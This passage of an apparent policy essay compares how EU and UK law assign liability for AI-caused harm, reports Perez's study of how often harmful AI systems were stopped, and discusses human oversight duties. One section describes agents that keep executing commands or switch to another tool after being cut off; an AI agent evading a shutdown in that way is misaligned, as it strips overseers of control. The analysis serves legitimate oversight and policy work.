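| Software | Unclear whether it counts as a product by itself | Counts, whether sold on a disk, downloaded or run in the cloud |
| Lost data | Not clearly included | Includes destroyed or corrupted data that the victim didn't use for work |
| Property damage below €500 | Excluded | Included |
| Evidence held by the company | Depends on national procedure | A court can order its disclosure if the claim is plausible |
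| Safety updates | The maker can usually escape liability for a defect that arose after the sale | The maker remains liable if the defect came from software, or a missing safety update, within its control |

The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It protects only individuals and excludes property and data used purely for work, so PocketOS couldn't have claimed under it for its database.

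Claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They don't have to show that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A better product on the market does not by itself prove that an older one was defective.

Proving a defect in complex software can be expensive. Courts must therefore presume one if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. They can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely. The maker can rebut each presumption.

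In Shavell's terms, the disclosure rules and presumptions raise *s*, the chance that a victim sues and wins. They don't change *W*, the maker's wealth, so a maker with little money and no insurance still has too little reason to take care.

The directive's preamble also states that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and that makers should expect some users of machinery to lose concentration. If a defect and another person's mistake together cause an injury, that mistake does not reduce what the maker owes the victim, though the maker can try to recover part of it from the other person under national law.

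### Britain moves responsibility away from the driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives a company much of the responsibility that a driver normally has. A vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or watching the road, ready to intervene immediately. A system such as Autopilot does not meet this test, so a driver using it keeps the usual responsibilities.

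Each self-driving vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the manufacturer or software developer. This company must ensure that the vehicle keeps driving safely and legally for as long as the authorisation lasts. Regulators can fine the company or suspend the authorisation, and withholding important safety information from them is a crime. By contrast, prosecutors used a general law against conspiracy to charge Boeing with misleading the FAA.

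The Act provides for two kinds of journey. In the first, nobody on board is responsible for taking over, so a *licensed operator* must detect and respond to problems during the trip. In the second, a *user-in-charge* sits where they could drive but doesn't have to while the system is on. This person is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself.

The immunity has limits. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive, insure the vehicle and make sure children wear seat belts. If the vehicle issues a *transition demand*, a request to take over, the immunity ends when the time allowed for the handover runs out. The immunity also doesn't protect anyone who tampers with the system.

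The transition demand has to be noticeable and allow enough time to take over, and the vehicle must deal safely with a person who never responds. Makers therefore cannot simply assume that the person will respond in time, as Boeing did with its four-second assumption. In terms of the earlier inequality, the maker has to provide a large enough *T* and a safe state in case *T* proves too short.

Under a 2018 law, victims have a simpler route to compensation. If a vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays them first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

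Much of the scheme depends on detailed regulations and a statement of safety principles. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the scheme fully in the second half of 2027, and planned to allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus-like services from spring 2026 under separate permits. In December 2025, it asked for evidence on how the regulations should work. Until the authorisation scheme begins, a person in the driver's seat cannot rely on the new immunity.

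### One accident under three laws

Suppose in 2029 a transport company runs a town's traffic lights and a driverless shuttle from one control room. Another company made the AI system that adjusts the lights. A road crew closes a lane and registers its work in the system. When traffic builds up, the system prepares to turn the closed lane's light green. It warns the supervisor that a crew is present and waits eight seconds before changing the light. The supervisor, who is handling several other alerts, misses the warning. The shuttle enters the lane and injures a worker.

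A few lines of ordinary software could have set a hard limit that kept the light red until the crew signed off, making the warning unnecessary.

| | Maker | Operator | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Must justify relying on a warning; authorities may fine it | Must show that it gave the supervisor enough training and support; authorities may fine it | Has no personal duty under Articles 9, 14 and 26 |
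| Product Liability Directive | Owes the worker compensation if the software was defective | Normally liable only under national law, for example for negligence | Normally liable only under national law |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act, if this happened in Britain | The shuttle's self-driving entity must explain why it didn't stop for the worker | Could lose its licence for responding badly to problems | Has no immunity, because it covers only a user-in-charge in the vehicle |

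The AI Act probably covers this system. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as an example of a high-risk use. The 2026 amendments exclude systems intended solely to optimise performance, so the maker might argue that it sold the software only to shorten queues. That argument would be weak for software that directly controls traffic lights, but it shows why a maker might describe its product carefully.

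Article 9 then counts strongly against the maker, because keeping one light red was technically feasible and the maker relied instead on the last and weakest measure on the article's list. The maker could reply that a locked signal might trap an ambulance, but that would justify a carefully controlled override, not leaving out the lock.

The breach would also help the worker in court, because a judge would probably presume that software that broke the AI Act's safety requirements was defective. But if the accident happened in early 2027 with newly sold software, the worker couldn't rely on high-risk duties that had not yet begun, even though the new directive would apply. The supervisor's mistake would not reduce the compensation the maker owed the worker.

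In Britain, the shuttle's insurer would probably pay the worker if the shuttle was at least partly to blame. A careful human driver would avoid hitting a visible worker even on a green light, so the shuttle's self-driving entity would have to explain its software. But the Automated Vehicles Act does not cover the maker of the traffic system, whose design created the danger. The insurer would have to pursue that company under ordinary law, and British product liability law still follows the 1985 directive.

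None of the three laws protects the supervisor from dismissal or from prosecution for negligence under national criminal law. In Tempe, prosecutors charged only the supervisor, Vasquez.

### What stopped harmful AI systems

Courts and regulators often act after harm has occurred, so Perez tried to measure how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Its May 2026 edition contained 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop rules for classifying incidents, then had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400.

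The models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez settled their disagreements with rules written beforehand and decided some of the hardest cases personally. AI was only incidental in 187 incidents, which left 1,213. In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The remaining 241 stops came from:

| Who or what stopped the system | Incidents |
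|---|---|
| A private company or other institution | 76 |
| A government agency | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic cutoff within the system | 32 |

The database collects reports of things that went wrong, and an automatic block that works is unlikely to make the news, so the 80% figure isn't the rate at which safeguards fail. The same bias probably explains part of the low count for automatic cutoffs.

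The definition of a stop is also hard to apply. After a security robot ran into a child at a shopping mall in 2016, the mall withdrew its robots within days. Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete. Yet Uber's suspension of testing after the Tempe crash and the grounding of the 737 MAX count as stops, although both came after people had died. Perhaps they count because they prevented further harm, but withdrawing the robots may have done that too.

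In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone had a way to stop the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing:

| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
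| Total | 506 | 126 | 80% |

COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, is an example of missing authority. Courts could have stopped using it, but no institution had a clear duty to review and withdraw it. The Williston crash is an example of missing technology, because the Tesla could not distinguish the truck from the bright sky.

Of the 51 cases of physical harm in which technology was the missing element, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems rather than vehicles or robots, mostly after self-harm or bad medical advice. But the pattern is similar when cases are grouped by the system's autonomy. Legal authority was the missing element in 87% of cases involving the least autonomous systems and only 14% of those involving agents, a category that includes self-driving cars.

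These results depend heavily on judgment. The two models agreed in 80% of cases on what stopped the system, but agreed in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez settled their disagreements, and also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, changing their answers in five.

The coding rules treated deepfakes and similar content on platforms as a legal problem, although reliable automatic screening for it doesn't exist either. Reclassifying 191 of the 506 legal cases as technical would reverse the overall majority. The finding on physical harm depends less on this rule, but it comes from only 64 incidents. If the finding is right, giving an official the power to stop a dangerous vehicle or robot will often achieve little unless someone also builds a way to stop it.

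### Few laws say how to stop an AI system

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping:

- the EU AI Act;
- two Chinese regulations;
- two Korean laws;
- Vietnam's AI law;
- a California law on labelling AI content.

Of these laws, only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and Vietnam's provide for stopping a running system. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or ending someone's right to use it. The Korean law allows the head of any central government agency to require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. In Vietnam, the authorities can require a suspension after a serious incident. Under the EU Act, the people overseeing the system decide whether to press the stop button. National authorities can order recalls but cannot order anyone to press the button.

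The survey somewhat understates what the law provides. Thirteen of the 40 instruments are similar US state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one would raise the share from seven in 40 to seven in 28. Perez also left out laws on particular activities, such as driving, so the survey excludes California's power to ban Waymo from freeways and the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, although both can be used to take AI-driven vehicles off the road.

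General laws can also fill gaps, though clumsily. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from everyone until it had trained a new safeguard. It restored worldwide access to the public model on July 1.

Agents are especially hard to stop because several companies may control different parts of them. One may run the model, another the program that carries out its instructions, and a third the servers. If the model stops, the program may still complete commands it has already received. If someone cuts off one tool, the program may try another. Stopping an agent also cannot recall an email it has already sent. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list interruptibility and human oversight among ten principles for managing agents,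 and conclude that no single company can make agents safe.

The EU Act relies mainly on a chain of notifications. Perez notes that the Act doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. The legal role of provider can also pass to a company that rebrands or substantially changes a high-risk system, even if the original developer still runs the underlying model. That company may then have the duty to act, although the developer is better able to do so.

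Perez proposes that companies maintain a way to stop an agent at each of these points, that a public authority have emergency power over the infrastructure, and that regulators have access to the evidence they need. A wrongly ordered shutdown could disrupt a hospital or a power grid, so Perez also wants the law to cover mistaken stops and safe restarts.

### Should the law require a supervisor?

Critics fear that oversight duties turn supervisors into what Elish and Tim Hwang call *liability sponges*, a term closely related to the moral crumple zone. The AI Act gives them some reason for concern, because it requires the provider to build a stop function and the deployer to assign someone to use it, but doesn't specify what evidence justifies stopping the system. Supervisors may anger their employer if they stop it too early, or take the blame for an accident if they wait too long.

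Article 14 also relies partly on supervisors being aware that people trust machines too much, known as automation bias, but this awareness is a weak safeguard against inattention. The supervisor in the invented accident could have known about automation bias and still missed one warning among several.

There are good reasons to keep the duties anyway. Human oversight can catch misuse and uses the designer never intended, a reason the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development gave in its AI principles, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. A hard limit works only against a danger someone anticipated. In Perez's data, institutions accounted for 209 of the 241 recorded stops, so people's decisions matter even if successful automatic stops are underreported.

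The AI Act places its oversight duties on companies, so a company that appoints a powerless supervisor breaks the law. Without those duties, companies would still employ people to watch their systems, but those people would lose a legal claim to training, support and the authority to say no.

Much therefore depends on what regulators accept as proof that oversight is effective. A job title and a training certificate prove little. Companies could plant realistic test warnings during ordinary shifts and measure how many their supervisors catch in time, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands among its approval prompts. If most supervisors miss them, the company knows its safeguard doesn't work, and punishing the next person who misses a real warning would be unfair. That person could still have to explain what happened, since people can be answerable for something without being at fault.
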